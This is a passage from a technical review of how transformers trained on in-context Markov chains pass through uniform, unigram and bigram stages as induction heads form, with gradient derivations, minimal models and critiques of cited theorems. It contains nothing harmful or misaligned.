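During the unigram stage, the first layer had a low previous-token score and a high effective number of positions, so it averaged broadly over the context. When the network switched to the bigram rule, the first layer's previous-token score rose sharply and its effective number of positions fell sharply. In the second layer, the matching score rose and the effective number fell. The matching score is the most specific sign, because a network that memorises chains from their transitions also develops previous-token attention but no matching. Gibson and colleagues used a matching score above 0.45 to identify induction heads.

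The wiring differed somewhat from the attention-only circuit. In the bigram stage of this network, the second layer mostly read the output of the first feedforward block, which had combined each token with the one before it. The attention scores would look much the same with either wiring. The order of the stages was also robust across the many architectural and data settings that Gibson and colleagues tried, and only a one-layer network failed to reach the stages that use transitions.

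### How much depends on the measurement

The uniform stage is the least substantial of the three. Before they learn anything, the networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, and the loss then drops quickly. Edelman and colleagues count this as a stage, whereas Gibson and colleagues begin their sequence with the unigram rule. With ten tokens, the uniform and unigram rules are so close that the distance curves hardly separate them. Gibson and colleagues note that with many chains, the network seems to resemble a memorising rule and the unigram rule at the same time, because these rules are both close to uniform.

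Attention scores also can't show whether a network uses the unigram rule, because an untrained network can attend almost evenly to the whole context, just as a network that uses the rule does. The two differ in whether later parts of the network turn the average into a prediction, and detecting that requires intervening in the network. After tracing the unigram circuit one connection at a time, Gibson and colleagues cut every connection outside it at once, and the predictions stayed reasonably close to those of the full network. Removing any connection from the circuit made the predictions worse. This is much stronger evidence for the unigram rule than a low KL divergence, though it comes from a single checkpoint, the one whose output was closest to the rule.

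The boundaries between stages also depend partly on definition. Edelman and colleagues shade their plot according to which of the three rules is nearest to the network's predictions, so every moment of training gets a label, however far the network is from all of them. A network that blends the unigram and bigram rules would be labeled as one or the other. This case is realistic, since a statistical induction head with soft matching computes such a blend. The shading then shows a sharp boundary where the predictions may have changed gradually.

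How sudden a change looks also depends on the time axis. Edelman and colleagues plot their curves against the number of sequences on a linear scale. Gibson and colleagues saved their networks at logarithmically spaced times, so the gaps between checkpoints grow during training, and a late change that falls between two checkpoints can look like a jump. Edelman and colleagues cite a warning by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) that changes in neural networks that look discontinuous under one measure can be continuous under another. In this task, however, the loss itself falls quickly on a linear time scale after a long period of little progress, so the abruptness is not just a product of the KL curves or the labels.

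The loss still falls slowly during the plateau, and the network may change a great deal without any visible effect on its output. Previous-token attention, which is half of the induction head, doesn't alter the output until matching begins. Before then, the output's distance from the unigram rule can be zero whether or not previous-token attention has formed.

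## Why is the unigram rule learned first?

The networks learn token frequencies first, even though a better estimate of the transitions would lower the loss from the first update onward. Possible causes are how much of the loss the unigram rule removes, its need for only one layer, its closeness to the starting weights, and the direction of the first gradients.

### Loss and the starting point

Runs with more tokens are evidence against the idea that networks learn the unigram rule first because it provides most of the possible reduction in loss. The rule achieves 61 per cent of that reduction with two tokens but only about an eighth with ten, and Gibson and colleagues still saw their ten-token networks settle near it first. Training also follows the local slope of the loss, so the size of the eventual gain can't by itself determine which path training takes.

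Simplicity alone doesn't determine the order either, so the size of the gain does matter in one respect. A network could predict from the current token alone, without attention. In two-token chains from the flat prior, the next token repeats the current one with probability 0.59, because a chain spends more time on tokens that it seldom leaves. Always giving a repeat probability 0.59 yields a loss 0.017 below the uniform rule's, at 0.677, while the unigram rule's loss is 0.129 below the uniform rule's. Predicting from the current token is simpler than the unigram rule on almost any definition, but Edelman and colleagues describe no pause at that loss, only a rapid drop to the unigram level.

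The starting weights are a better candidate explanation. An untrained network already spreads its attention evenly, as the unigram rule requires, so it only has to learn to turn the average into a prediction. The bigram rule needs two sharp attention patterns, which are far from the starting weights. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) mentions an earlier analysis in which the starting weights already made different attention heads attend to different tokens. The stages did not appear in that analysis, as we would expect if they depend on the starting weights, but it also split training into three separate parts, which may also explain their absence.

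We need the gradients to explain why the weights move towards the unigram rule, because being close to it doesn't explain the movement. But a full transformer has too many weights for us to work out the gradients by hand.

### The minimal model

Edelman and colleagues therefore reduced the two-layer network to the two parts that the induction head uses. Their minimal model has a C × C matrix W for matching and a vector v for relative position, where v(k) applies to the token k steps back.

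To predict the token after position N, the model gives every earlier position i a score:

score(i) = Σ u(k) · W(current token, token k steps before i), where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The output for a token is the sum of the scores of all positions where that token appears. In the conference version, the weights u(k) come from a softmax of v, so they are positive and sum to 1. In the preprint, u(k) is v(k).

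Suppose all the weight lies on k = 1 and W is the identity matrix. A position then scores 1 if the token before it equals the current token and 0 otherwise. For the sequence B A B A A B A B A, the outputs are 1 for A and 3 for B, the counts the bigram rule uses. If all entries of W are equal instead, every position has the same score, so the outputs are proportional to the counts the unigram rule uses, 5 for A and 4 for B.

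The outputs are counts, but cross-entropy loss takes log probabilities as input. Edelman and colleagues note that linearly rescaling the counts makes up for most of the difference and in practice gives a loss close to the optimum.

### The first gradient step

In the conference version, W and v both start at zero, so the model begins with the uniform rule. Write π(j) for the long-run share of token j and P(m, s) for the probability that s follows m. In a long sequence, the first step raises the entry W(m, l) in proportion to N times the average over chains of

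π(m) · π(l) · (Σ P(m, s) π(s) − 1/C), where the sum runs over all tokens s.

The sum inside the brackets is the probability that the token after an m equals a token picked at random from the sequence. The bracket is therefore positive when token counts help predict what follows m, and negative when they make the prediction worse.

In a chain where A repeats with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, A makes up 0.8 of the sequence. After an A, the next token matches a token picked at random from the sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the bracket is 0.24. After a B, the probability is 0.44 and the bracket is −0.06. Multiplying by the shares gives the push on each entry of W.

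| Push on W from this chain | Earlier token A | Earlier token B |
|---|---|---|
| Current token A | 0.154 | 0.038 |
| Current token B | −0.010 | −0.002 |

The entry for A with A gets by far the largest push. Both entries in the top row have the same bracket, 0.24, but the push on the diagonal entry is four times as large because A is four times as common as B.

Under the flat prior for two tokens, the push on W averages 0.045 for each diagonal entry and 0.011 for each off-diagonal entry, a ratio of almost exactly four. W thus gains the diagonal bias that matching attention needs. This bias comes from token frequencies, since the leading term depends on how well the tokens' long-run frequencies predict the next token and is zero on chains without unigram signal. Edelman and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a mixture of chains with independent tokens and chains without unigram signal,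 where nearly all of the first step's gradient comes from the chains with independent tokens.

The vector v gets no gradient when all entries of W are equal. Because the weights u(k) always sum to 1, every position then has the same score wherever the first layer attends, so moving weight from one distance to another does not change the output.

The preprint has a slightly different result because its v has no softmax. W and v start at the same small constant, and raising any entry of v raises the scores. The first step increases v(k) in proportion to (N − k)(N − k + 1)/2. The entry for the current position grows most, but only because the model uses it at every position, whereas it can use the entry for k steps back only at positions with at least k predecessors. With N = 100, the entry for the current position grows only 2 per cent more than the entry for the previous token, and about four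 times as much as the entry for fifty steps back. These increases in v don't help the model find the previous token.

Edelman and colleagues argue in the preprint that this leads to the unigram rule. If W changes little in its first steps, it stays nearly flat. Combining a flat W with a v that favours the current position is one way to implement the unigram rule in this model. They suspect that a similar mechanism produces the stages in transformers.

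W doesn't have to be flat for the model to stay close to the unigram rule in long contexts, as long as the first layer averages evenly. Suppose W has 0.045 on the diagonal and 0.011 elsewhere. The score of position i is then 0.011 plus 0.034 times the share of the current token among the first i tokens. In a long sequence that share stabilizes, so almost all positions have nearly the same score, and the outputs are again nearly proportional to the token counts. The same holds for any W that gives positive scores. The first gradient step changes only W, so it can't take the model much beyond the unigram rule in long contexts.

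### The second step and the odd distances

Once W is larger on its diagonal, v matters. The score of a position now depends on whether the first layer's average contains the current token, and the right distance makes that informative. In the conference version, the second step changes v(k) in proportion to (ln(N + 1) − ln(k + 1)) times the average over chains of

Σ π(m)² P(m, s) (Pᵏ(m, s) − π(s)), where the sum runs over all m and s.

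Here Pᵏ(m, s) is the probability that the chain goes from m to s in k steps. The expression is large if a token's effect k steps later resembles its effect on the next token. Edelman and colleagues give the values for two tokens at the first three distances, and the same integral gives the others.

| Steps back (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the flat prior | 0.011 | 0.034 | −0.002 | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.007 |

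The previous token gets the strongest push, three times that of the current position. The preprint reaches the same ranking by a longer route, with 0.125 for the previous token and 0.102 for the current position. (Its printed formula for the former comes out negative because of a slipped sign.)

The table also shows, unexpectedly, that tokens three and five steps back get a clear push, while those two and four steps back get almost none. The cause is the second eigenvalue, which for two tokens is the sum of the staying probabilities minus 1. The chain tends to repeat tokens when this eigenvalue is positive and to alternate when it is negative. In an alternating chain such as A B A B, the token three steps back differs from the present one, as the previous token does, while the token two steps back is the same. In a repeating chain, the tokens at all short distances tend to agree. Distance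 three is therefore a fair substitute for distance one in both kinds of chain, whereas distance two misleads in alternating chains.

When the chain's two tokens have the same staying probability, the expression in the table reduces to λ^(k + 1)/4, where λ is the second eigenvalue. If λ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average is 1/(4(k + 2)) for odd k and zero for even k. The preprint calls this a preference for even positions because it numbers the current position as one.

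Full transformers develop the same preference for odd distances shortly before the second drop in loss. Edelman and colleagues report that their analysis suggested the pattern before they confirmed it in transformers. This is the best evidence that the minimal model's first layer learns similarly to a real network's. The conference version replaces the preprint's derivation with a conjecture that a careful analysis of the second step would recover the pattern, though the values above already show it at short distances.

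The two layers also learn at very different speeds. In the conference version, the first-step gradient of W grows in proportion to N, but the second-step gradient of v grows only with the logarithm of N. At N = 100, the leading terms are about 4.6 for a diagonal entry of W and 0.13 for v(1), even if W's diagonal entries already exceed its other entries by 1. This fits a quick first drop in loss and a much later second one.

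In a later expansion around the unigram rule by Gibson and colleagues, the first layer does not have to wait entirely for the second, because previous-token attention also grows slightly without matching attention. Their theory predicts that replacing the second-to-last token after generating the sequence would remove this direct growth, so that previous-token attention would grow only through matching attention. The exact zero in the 2024 calculation therefore comes from the minimal model.

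### What two steps can prove

Both versions of the paper prove that two gradient steps are enough to find the bigram statistics, but on different assumptions.

The preprint's theorem covers two tokens and very long sequences. It uses a margin loss, which adds a penalty whenever a wrong token's output comes within a set margin of the correct token's output. Edelman and colleagues make the margin so large that every wrong token is always penalized, which makes the loss linear in the outputs. The first step uses chains from the flat prior. For the second, they switch to chains in which both tokens have the same probability of repeating, within ε of one half, and apply weight decay with coefficient 1, which erases what W learned in the first step. The outputs are then the bigram counts times a factor of order ε⁴, with errors of order ε⁶.

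The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The new chains have no unigram signal, and the weight decay removes the flat part of W that would otherwise keep unigram counts in the output. The factor is also tiny, of order 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. The direction is right, but the model would need much more training to predict well. The preprint is inconsistent about the step sizes. Its main text has the larger learning rate in the first step, while the proof uses 1/N² in the first and 1/N in the second.

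The conference version replaces the margin loss with cross-entropy, drops the change of data and the weight decay, and starts from zero. The chains come either from the flat prior on two tokens or, for any number of tokens, from a mixture of chains without unigram signal and chains of independent tokens. The first step must be of order 1/N² and the second at least of order N.

The drawback of these weaker assumptions is that the model ends up with a mixture of the two rules. In the two-token example, W keeps its four-to-one ratio, so each position that follows an earlier copy of the current token counts four times as much as any other. If half of the positions match, the bigram rule makes up 60 per cent of the mixture. This is soft matching, as in the trained circuits, with a rather weak preference for matches.

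Real training runs took between one and two thousand small updates with a different optimiser. The theorems show that W must develop its diagonal before v can pick out the previous token, but they don't describe the training in between.

### A model that hardly stops at the unigram rule

The preprint's explanation fits its own minimal model poorly. According to its calculation, the model's first gradients lead to the unigram rule, but in training the model spent little time at that rule, unlike the minimal model in the conference version.

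In the preprint, W started at zero in the run but at the same constant as v in the calculation. This difference is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the first step from W = 0 still changes only W and gives it the diagonal bias.

A more likely reason is the missing softmax. Without it, the gradient of v after the first step grows in proportion to N instead of log N. The gradient of W also grows faster, in proportion to N² instead of N, but it is multiplied by the small starting value of v. The preprint's model may therefore start to favour the previous token while its outputs are still small and its predictions close to uniform. It may never have settled on the unigram rule because v grew too early. The conference version also changed the learning rate, so the published runs can't confirm this.

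The first gradients therefore explain only part of the behaviour. They determine which weights move first, and with an even first layer the result can't be much better than the unigram rule. Whether the network reaches that rule and stays near it seems to depend on how much faster W learns than v. Transformers have a softmax in their first layer, so the conference model resembles them more closely.

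### The same order with one layer and one chain

In the Markov task, the unigram rule needs one layer and the bigram rule needs two, so we can't tell from this task whether the difference in depth causes the learning order. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes that difference by training a one-layer transformer on a single fixed chain. The network can store the chain's transitions in its weights, and one attention layer is enough to use them.

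In their chain, the next token repeats the current one with probability λ and is otherwise a fresh draw from the stationary distribution. One token is common and the others are equally rare. All weights start at random values of size ε, close to zero.

With attention weights this small, the layer averages evenly over the context. In a long sequence, that average is the stationary distribution whatever the last token is, so the later weights can learn from it only how often each token occurs overall. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens, building on an earlier theorem by two of them. At zero, the gradient for the attention weights vanishes, and the gradient for the other weights has a single direction, which depends on the token frequencies. The embedding and output weights line up with that direction in a time of order ln(1/ε), an effect known as condensation, while the attention weights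 stay at size ε.

The network then approaches a saddle point where it predicts the stationary distribution after every token. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. Near this one, small changes to the embedding and output weights die out, while the attention weights grow exponentially along one direction, at a rate proportional to λ, which is also the chain's second eigenvalue. If the tokens were independent, λ would be zero and there would be nothing to learn beyond the stationary distribution.

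This network learns token frequencies before transitions even though it needs only one layer for both, so the order doesn't require a difference in depth. As in the Markov task, attention starts out even and passes on only the average of the context. That makes the starting point and the first gradients the strongest candidate causes. They are closely connected, since the even attention is why the first gradients point to frequencies.

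The comparison holds only for the first stage. In a single fixed chain, the network stores the frequencies in its weights, whereas in the Markov task it has to count them again in each context. After the saddle, attention in the one-layer network shifts towards the most common token and later weakens. No induction head forms. Chen and colleagues found the same cycle on the text datasets WikiText and TinyStories.

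### Training as a passage between saddle points

Several recent papers treat training in general as a series of such moves from one saddle point to the next. The loss hardly changes near each saddle and drops quickly between them.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the broadest account. It measures a solution's complexity by the number of units it uses, where a unit is a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head. For any point where a small network's gradient is zero, a larger network of the same design has a corresponding point with the same predictions and zero gradient. In the larger network this point is usually a saddle, because the extra units can lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues also show that paths connect these points. Along each path the large network behaves like a smaller one,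 with one more unit in use on each successive path.

Training follows these paths only if some weights grow much faster than others. In linear networks, the difference in speed comes from the data. Suppose the weights start at size ε and the strongest pattern in the data has twice the growth rate of the next. When the first pattern is fully learned, the second has reached a size of only about √ε. This is 0.01 for ε = 0.0001, so the patterns are learned in clear stages, but about 0.3 for ε = 0.1, so the stages overlap. In linear attention (attention without the softmax), the difference comes from the random starting weights, which give one head a lead over the others.

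*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) extends this account to multi-head softmax attention. Its task depends on a few past positions of unequal importance. All heads first compete for the most important position, then specialise one after another in the rest.

The Markov networks fit this account only loosely. Edelman and colleagues used one head per layer, so the unigram and bigram rules differ in the number of heads only in that the first-layer head is idle under the unigram rule. The saddles that Zhang and colleagues see during training also require units that can be switched off entirely or scaled up and down. A softmax head can't be switched off because it always outputs an average of its inputs, and their analysis of the training path covers linear attention instead. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* finds that the unigram rule in the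 Markov task is a near-stationary point rather than an exact saddle, with a small gradient that vanishes only in a limit.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) raises the related objection that such explanations for transformers assume diagonal attention and starting weights that tend to zero. Most of the theory also describes plain gradient descent, and the order of learning can change under another optimiser, as in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Edelman and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW from a standard random start. They varied the random seed across runs but not the scale of the starting weights, so it is still unknown whether larger starting weights would shorten or remove the unigram stage in this task.

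## Why does training stall at the unigram rule?

A network on the unigram plateau still makes large errors. In the chain where A repeats with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, it gives A a probability of 0.8 after every B, although the true probability is 0.4. These errors don't produce a strong gradient because they cancel in the average over sequences. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* proves a theorem about this cancellation for rules that use too short a history.

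### How the errors cancel

Let q(s) be the probability that the network gives to token s, and P(m, s) the true probability of s after the current token m. The expected loss on a sequence is −Σ P(m, s) ln q(s), so its slope with respect to a weight w is −Σ P(m, s) ∂ln q(s)/∂w. The q(s) always sum to 1, which makes Σ q(s) ∂ln q(s)/∂w equal to zero. Adding this zero and averaging gives

slope = average over chains and sequences of Σ (q(s) − P(m, s)) · ∂ln q(s)/∂w, where the sum runs over all tokens s.

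The term in brackets is the error, the prediction minus the truth. The other factor, the sensitivity, measures how strongly the prediction for s responds to a small change in w. The loss has a nonzero slope in w only if the errors and the sensitivities vary together.

For some weights, the sensitivity is the same in every long sequence from a given chain, so only the average error matters. The weights that turn the average of the context into a prediction are an example, because that average approaches the stationary distribution whatever the last token is. In the example chain, the errors in the probability of A are as follows:

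| Current token | Share of positions | True probability of A | Error of the uniform rule | Error of the unigram rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average | | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

The uniform rule gives A too little probability on average, so a weight that raises A's probability everywhere lowers the loss. The unigram rule gives A too little after an A and too much after a B, and the two errors balance exactly. If g(s) is a sensitivity that depends only on the chain, its contribution to the slope is

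Σ g(s) (π(s) − Σ π(m) P(m, s)) = 0, where the outer sum runs over s and the inner one over m.

The inner sum equals π(s) in every chain, because this is what makes π the stationary distribution.

The same calculation explains why training passes the uniform rule quickly. Suppose the network multiplies the token frequencies by a weight w and applies a softmax, so that it follows the uniform rule at w = 0. With two tokens and the flat prior, the slope of the loss at w = 0 is 0.5 − 0.614 = −0.114, where 0.614 is the average chance that two tokens picked at random from a long sequence are the same. This slope exists from the start of training because an untrained network attends evenly to all tokens, which already gives it their frequencies.

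Under the paper's general condition, the gradient is zero when the sensitivities depend only on the chain and the last few tokens, and the network predicts the correct probabilities given those tokens. Sequences from the same chain that end in the same tokens then share sensitivities, and their errors average to zero. The unigram rule is the case where the number of last tokens is zero. In a chain where each token depends on the previous two, the bigram rule also meets the condition. It is wrong on most sequences but right on average after each token.

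### The theorem and its transformer

The theorem concerns k-gram rules. A k-gram rule averages the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the sequence's last k − 1 tokens. The unigram rule is the case k = 1, and the bigram rule is the case k = 2.

The model is a simplified two-layer transformer. Each first-layer head takes its attention scores from a free table over pairs of positions, so the scores don't depend on the tokens. The network concatenates the heads' outputs instead of adding them. A single second-layer head compares these outputs, and the prediction is its weighted average of the original tokens. The network has no feedforward block or final softmax. An appendix sketches an extension to a more standard design that adds the heads' outputs and includes a feedforward block that takes logarithms.

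To carry out a k-gram rule, k − 1 first-layer heads each fetch the token at one fixed distance, and the second layer compares the fetched tokens. A number c sets the size of all these attention scores. The remaining heads are switched off, which means that they write nothing and the second layer reads nothing from them. At these weights, the theorem bounds the size of the gradient by two terms:

√c · (expected squared error of the k-gram estimate) + N · √c · e^(−c), up to constant factors.

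The error in the first term is the difference between the rule's estimate and the true probability given the last k − 1 tokens. The cancellation is exact only with the true probabilities, and a finite sequence gives only an estimate of them. The second term comes from positions that don't match but still get a little attention. The proof bounds this term using the fact that a softmax weight close to zero barely changes when the attention scores change. Both terms vanish if N and c grow together in a suitable way, so the paper calls these points near-stationary.

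The share of A in a sequence is an average over N tokens, so its expected squared error falls as 1/N, not exponentially in N as the main text states. In the example chain, the expected squared errors for the two tokens add up to about 0.96/N, which is about 0.01 at N = 100 and 0.001 at N = 1,000. The probability that the share misses its long-run value by more than some fixed amount does fall exponentially, but the theorem uses the expected squared error. The appendix lemma behind this step proves only that the estimates converge as N grows, not how fast. The error is larger for higher k because only matching positions count, and with C tokens there are typically about N/C^(k − 1) of them.

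The conclusion still holds after the correction. If c = 2 ln N, both terms are of order √(ln N)/N. If c grows in proportion to N, as the paper suggests, the first term falls only as 1/√N, which still tends to zero. The printed proof also replaces an error with its square at one step, but the missing linear term changes sign from sequence to sequence and should nearly average out. Gibson and colleagues calculated first-order slopes at the unigram rule in their own model, and these shrink as 1/N and (ln N)/N, which also agrees with an order of roughly 1/N.

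At the paper's own weights for the unigram rule (k = 1), the gradient is exactly zero at every sequence length, not only in the limit, regardless of the chain's statistics. Every head is switched off at these weights. The second layer's scores come from the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and both are zero, as are the matrices that determine what the first layer writes. Changing any one of these matrices alone therefore leaves the output unchanged.

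We also can't use this transformer to study how a network arrives at the unigram rule. Its prediction is always an average of the tokens in the context, so with small starting weights it begins at the unigram rule and skips the uniform stage and the first drop in loss.

### Why the current token doesn't help by itself

The cancellation argument doesn't cover weights that respond to the current token. A network with such a weight might improve on the unigram rule without building an induction head, by favouring or avoiding repetition. For example, it could multiply the current token's unigram probability by e^b and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Either a direct connection from the current token to the output or a second layer that compares the current token with the earlier tokens themselves could do this.

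The weight b should be positive for chains that tend to repeat tokens and negative for chains that tend to alternate. But b has to be the same for all chains, and the second eigenvalue averages zero over the flat prior. For two tokens, the best b is about −0.12, slightly negative because strongly alternating chains tend to have even token shares, where the adjustment matters most. The gain is about 0.001 nats, while the gap between the unigram and bigram rules is 0.083 nats.

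Gibson and colleagues found much the same in their simplified network, with a separate weight for predicting that the last token repeats. The weight started at 1/4, and training quickly drove it to zero because repetition is a poor guess on average over the prior.

### A product of two small numbers

A large gain takes both previous-token attention and matching attention. Let d be the share of first-layer attention that goes to the previous token on top of even attention, and let β again be the strength of matching. For long contexts and small β, the loss is approximately

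loss = unigram loss − I · d · β.

For a two-token chain, I is 2λ²π(A)π(B), where λ is the second eigenvalue. I is 0.08 in the example chain and averages 0.068 over the flat prior. At position 100, a previous-token score of δ = 1 gives d ≈ 0.017. If β is also 1, the formula gives a gain of only about 0.001 nats.

The formula also shows that weights can carry out the unigram rule without being near-stationary. When β = 0, the predictions are the same at every d, but the slope of the loss in β is zero at d = 0 and −0.068 at d = 1. So of two networks with identical predictions and losses, one can be stalled while the other is about to improve. The theorem covers only particular weights that carry out the rule.

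The effect on training is easiest to see in a toy loss with the same form, L = −xy. Its slopes are −y in x and −x in y, and both are zero at the origin. The origin is a saddle point, since the loss falls if x and y grow together. In continuous time, gradient descent makes x grow at rate y and y at rate x. If both start at a small value ε, they grow as ε·eᵗ and reach 1 at time ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001:

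| Time | x and y | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 2.3 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9.2 | 1 | 1 |

For three quarters of the time, the loss falls by only one per cent of its total drop. The logarithm of the weights grows steadily throughout and shows no stall. In the toy model, x and y can both grow negative as easily as both grow positive. In the model of Gibson and colleagues, the small first-order slopes break this tie in favour of the induction head.

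With more factors, the escape is much slower. If the loss is −xyz and all three factors start at ε, they take a time of about 1/ε to reach 1. For ε = 0.01 that is about 100, compared with 4.6 for two factors. The paper's weights for the unigram rule involve three factors, since a useful match needs a query matrix, a key matrix and a first-layer head with nonzero output. Networks in experiments normally start from random weights that are small but not this close to zero, so they should escape sooner.

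The toy model describes plain gradient descent. AdamW and the related optimiser Adam, which the experiments in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* used, rescale each step, so a small gradient doesn't by itself mean small steps. Training with them should suffer more when the useful part of the gradient is small compared with its random variation from batch to batch, because the steps then point in inconsistent directions. This is likely near the unigram rule, where the useful part nearly vanishes while individual sequences still produce large errors.

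In the paper's own runs on chains with longer memory, the gradient stayed small during plateaus and spiked between them. But most explanations would predict a small gradient wherever the loss curve is flat, so these plots can't show that the network was close to the weights in the theorem.

The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches these points or how it leaves them. A point with a small gradient could be a minimum, a saddle or part of a long gentle slope, and the theorem doesn't calculate the curvature needed to tell which. The paper suggests that either curvature or random noise eventually lets the network escape. Its argument also extends to rules that match other subsets of the recent tokens, at least for sequences of fixed length, so the landscape may contain near-stationary points that training never approaches. The analysis omits weight decay, which pulls weights towards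 zero and was used in the AdamW runs.

### A proof that starts away from the saddle

If training stalls because both halves of the induction circuit are weak, a network that starts with one half in place should not stall at the same saddle. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that a two-layer transformer can learn an induction circuit from such a start. Their theorem covers chains in which each token depends on one or more earlier tokens, including first-order chains.

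The network has several first-layer heads that can attend only to a short window of recent tokens. A polynomial feedforward layer selects which heads to use. At the start of training, head 1 attends mostly to the previous token, head 2 to the token before that, and so on. In the experiments, each head's favoured token had a score of 3 and the other two tokens in the window had 0.01, so the favoured token received about 91 per cent of the attention. A single number a sets the strength of matching in the second layer. It starts at 0.01, so matching is very weak at first.

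Training then proceeds in three stages, each of which changes only one group of weights:

1. The feedforward layer learns which earlier tokens are informative.
2. The heads for those tokens sharpen until each copies a single token.
3. The strength of matching, a, increases.

In terms of the toy loss, x starts near 0.9 instead of near zero. If x stays there, y grows at a constant rate of 0.9 and reaches 1 after about 1.1 units of time, however small it was at the start. The slope in a is also well away from zero when the third stage begins.

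The analysis without stages that *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* mentions avoids the saddle, but the loss must still be flat for most of the run. During the first two stages, *a* stays at 0.01, so a perfect match gets only about one per cent more weight than a non-match and the predictions remain close to the token frequencies. In the experiments, these stages took 2,000 and 50,000 passes over the training data, and the last stage took 5,000. In the theorem, the lengths of the first two stages are inversely proportional to the starting value of *a*. The product still slows learning in these stages, because the gradient for the other weights is weak while matching is weak.

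Chen and colleagues trained in stages mainly to make the analysis tractable. They also trained all the weights together, with additional matrices in the first layer, on chains that depended on the previous two tokens. The feedforward layer first favoured the wrong pair, the tokens two and three steps back. Much later it switched to the correct pair and the loss dropped sharply, although the heads had favoured the right tokens from the start. So a head start on copying didn't prevent a late, abrupt drop when the network still had to learn which copies to use. A first-order chain with one head per layer doesn't require that choice, so this run doesn't show whether the same head start would shorten the unigram plateau.

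## What ends the stall, and what sets its length?

Near the unigram rule, the product of the strengths of previous-token attention and matching attention lowers the loss equally whether both strengths are positive or both are negative. Yet Edelman and colleagues' model reached the bigram rule with all ten random seeds, after stalls of similar length. Gibson and colleagues explain this with weak correlations in the data, which tilt the loss surface slightly towards the induction head. They calculate this tilt in a very small model and use it to derive how the stall lengthens with context length.

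### A transformer with eight numbers

The small model simplifies their two-layer network. Each token becomes a vector with a single 1 in its own place, and each attention layer writes to a separate block. The model uses a learned bias for each distance instead of rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares. It also drops the first feedforward block and replaces the final one with a weighted average.

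Symmetry reduces the number of parameters further. The prior treats all tokens alike, so a matrix that compares tokens needs only one value on its diagonal and one off it. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so only the difference between these two values matters, which leaves one number per matrix. The first layer has one such matrix, and the second has four because it can compare the current token or its first-layer copy with another token or that token's copy. The output mixes four paths with weights that sum to 1, which adds three free numbers, for a total of eight plus the position biases.

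- Path A repeats the current token.
- Path B uses the first layer's average of the context.
- Path C uses the second layer's average of the context.
- Path D uses the second layer's average of what the first layer wrote.

At the start, attention is even, and paths B, C and D all give the unigram rule in a long context. The model is on the plateau once the weight of path A has fallen to zero and each of the other three paths has a weight of 1/3.

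To test the symmetry argument, Gibson and colleagues trained the model without forcing its matrices into the reduced form. The diagonal entries still grew equally. The transition involved only two quantities in the attention weights: δ (the first layer's extra score for the previous token) and β (the second layer's strength of matching). The loss plateaued at the unigram level and then dropped sharply, as in full transformers.

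### The push on previous-token attention

If δ rises slightly above zero, path B at the last position moves about δ/N of its attention to the previous token. This helps if the next token matches the previous one more often than expected from the token frequencies, which happens if the chain tends to return to the state it was in two steps earlier.

Cross-entropy rewards extra probability on a rare token more than on a common one. With this included, the slope of the loss in δ is −F/(3N), where F is the average over chains of

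Σ (P²(s, s) − π(s)), where the sum runs over all tokens s.

Here P²(s, s) is the probability that the chain is back at s after two steps. In the chain with staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.85 for A and 0.40 for B. Their long-run shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so F = (0.85 − 0.8) + (0.40 − 0.2) = 0.25.

For two tokens, F equals λ², the square of the second eigenvalue, so it is never negative. Chains that repeat and chains that alternate both tend to return after two steps. With more tokens a single chain can push the wrong way. A chain that cycles from A to B to C and back to A never returns after two steps, and its F is −1. The average over the prior is still positive:

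F = (C − 1)/(C²α + C),

where α is the parameter of the Dirichlet prior and equals 1 for the flat prior. This gives 1/6 for two tokens and about 0.08 for ten.

The excess comes entirely from cases where the chain stays on the same token for two steps. The probability of returning through another token is the product of entries from two independent rows of the matrix, so its average equals chance. The probability of staying twice is the square of a single entry, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. With two tokens, this average is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

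Path D also pushes δ upwards, but much less, because the tendency to return fades within a few steps. The main push comes from path B, which has no role in the finished induction head. With two tokens, the same calculation for a token k steps back gives λ^(k + 1), so this push favors odd distances, as Edelman and colleagues saw in their transformers.

### The push on matching attention

Path C drives the growth of matching attention. When δ is zero, the first layer writes a uniform average of the tokens up to position i, so the second layer's score for position i is β times the fraction of those tokens that match the current token. This average includes the token just before i, with weight 1/i. So if the current token is A, positions that follow an A, which are the ones the bigram rule needs, tend to score slightly higher than others.

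The advantage is tiny at late positions, but it adds up over the sequence to the harmonic sum H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58. The slope of the loss in β is approximately −I · H/(3N), where I is the average over chains of

Σ π(m)² (Σ P(m, s)²/π(s) − 1), where the outer sum runs over m and the inner one over s.

This I also appears in the product term of the loss. The term in brackets measures how far row m of the transition matrix is from the stationary distribution. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so every chain whose neighbouring tokens are dependent contributes a positive amount.

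The formula leaves out some correlations. The first layer's even average at position i also includes the token at i, again with weight 1/i. This raises the score of positions that hold the current token, which amounts to predicting a repeat. Gibson and colleagues could not prove that this effect is harmless in every chain, but found numerically that it is negligible on average for their prior with ten tokens.

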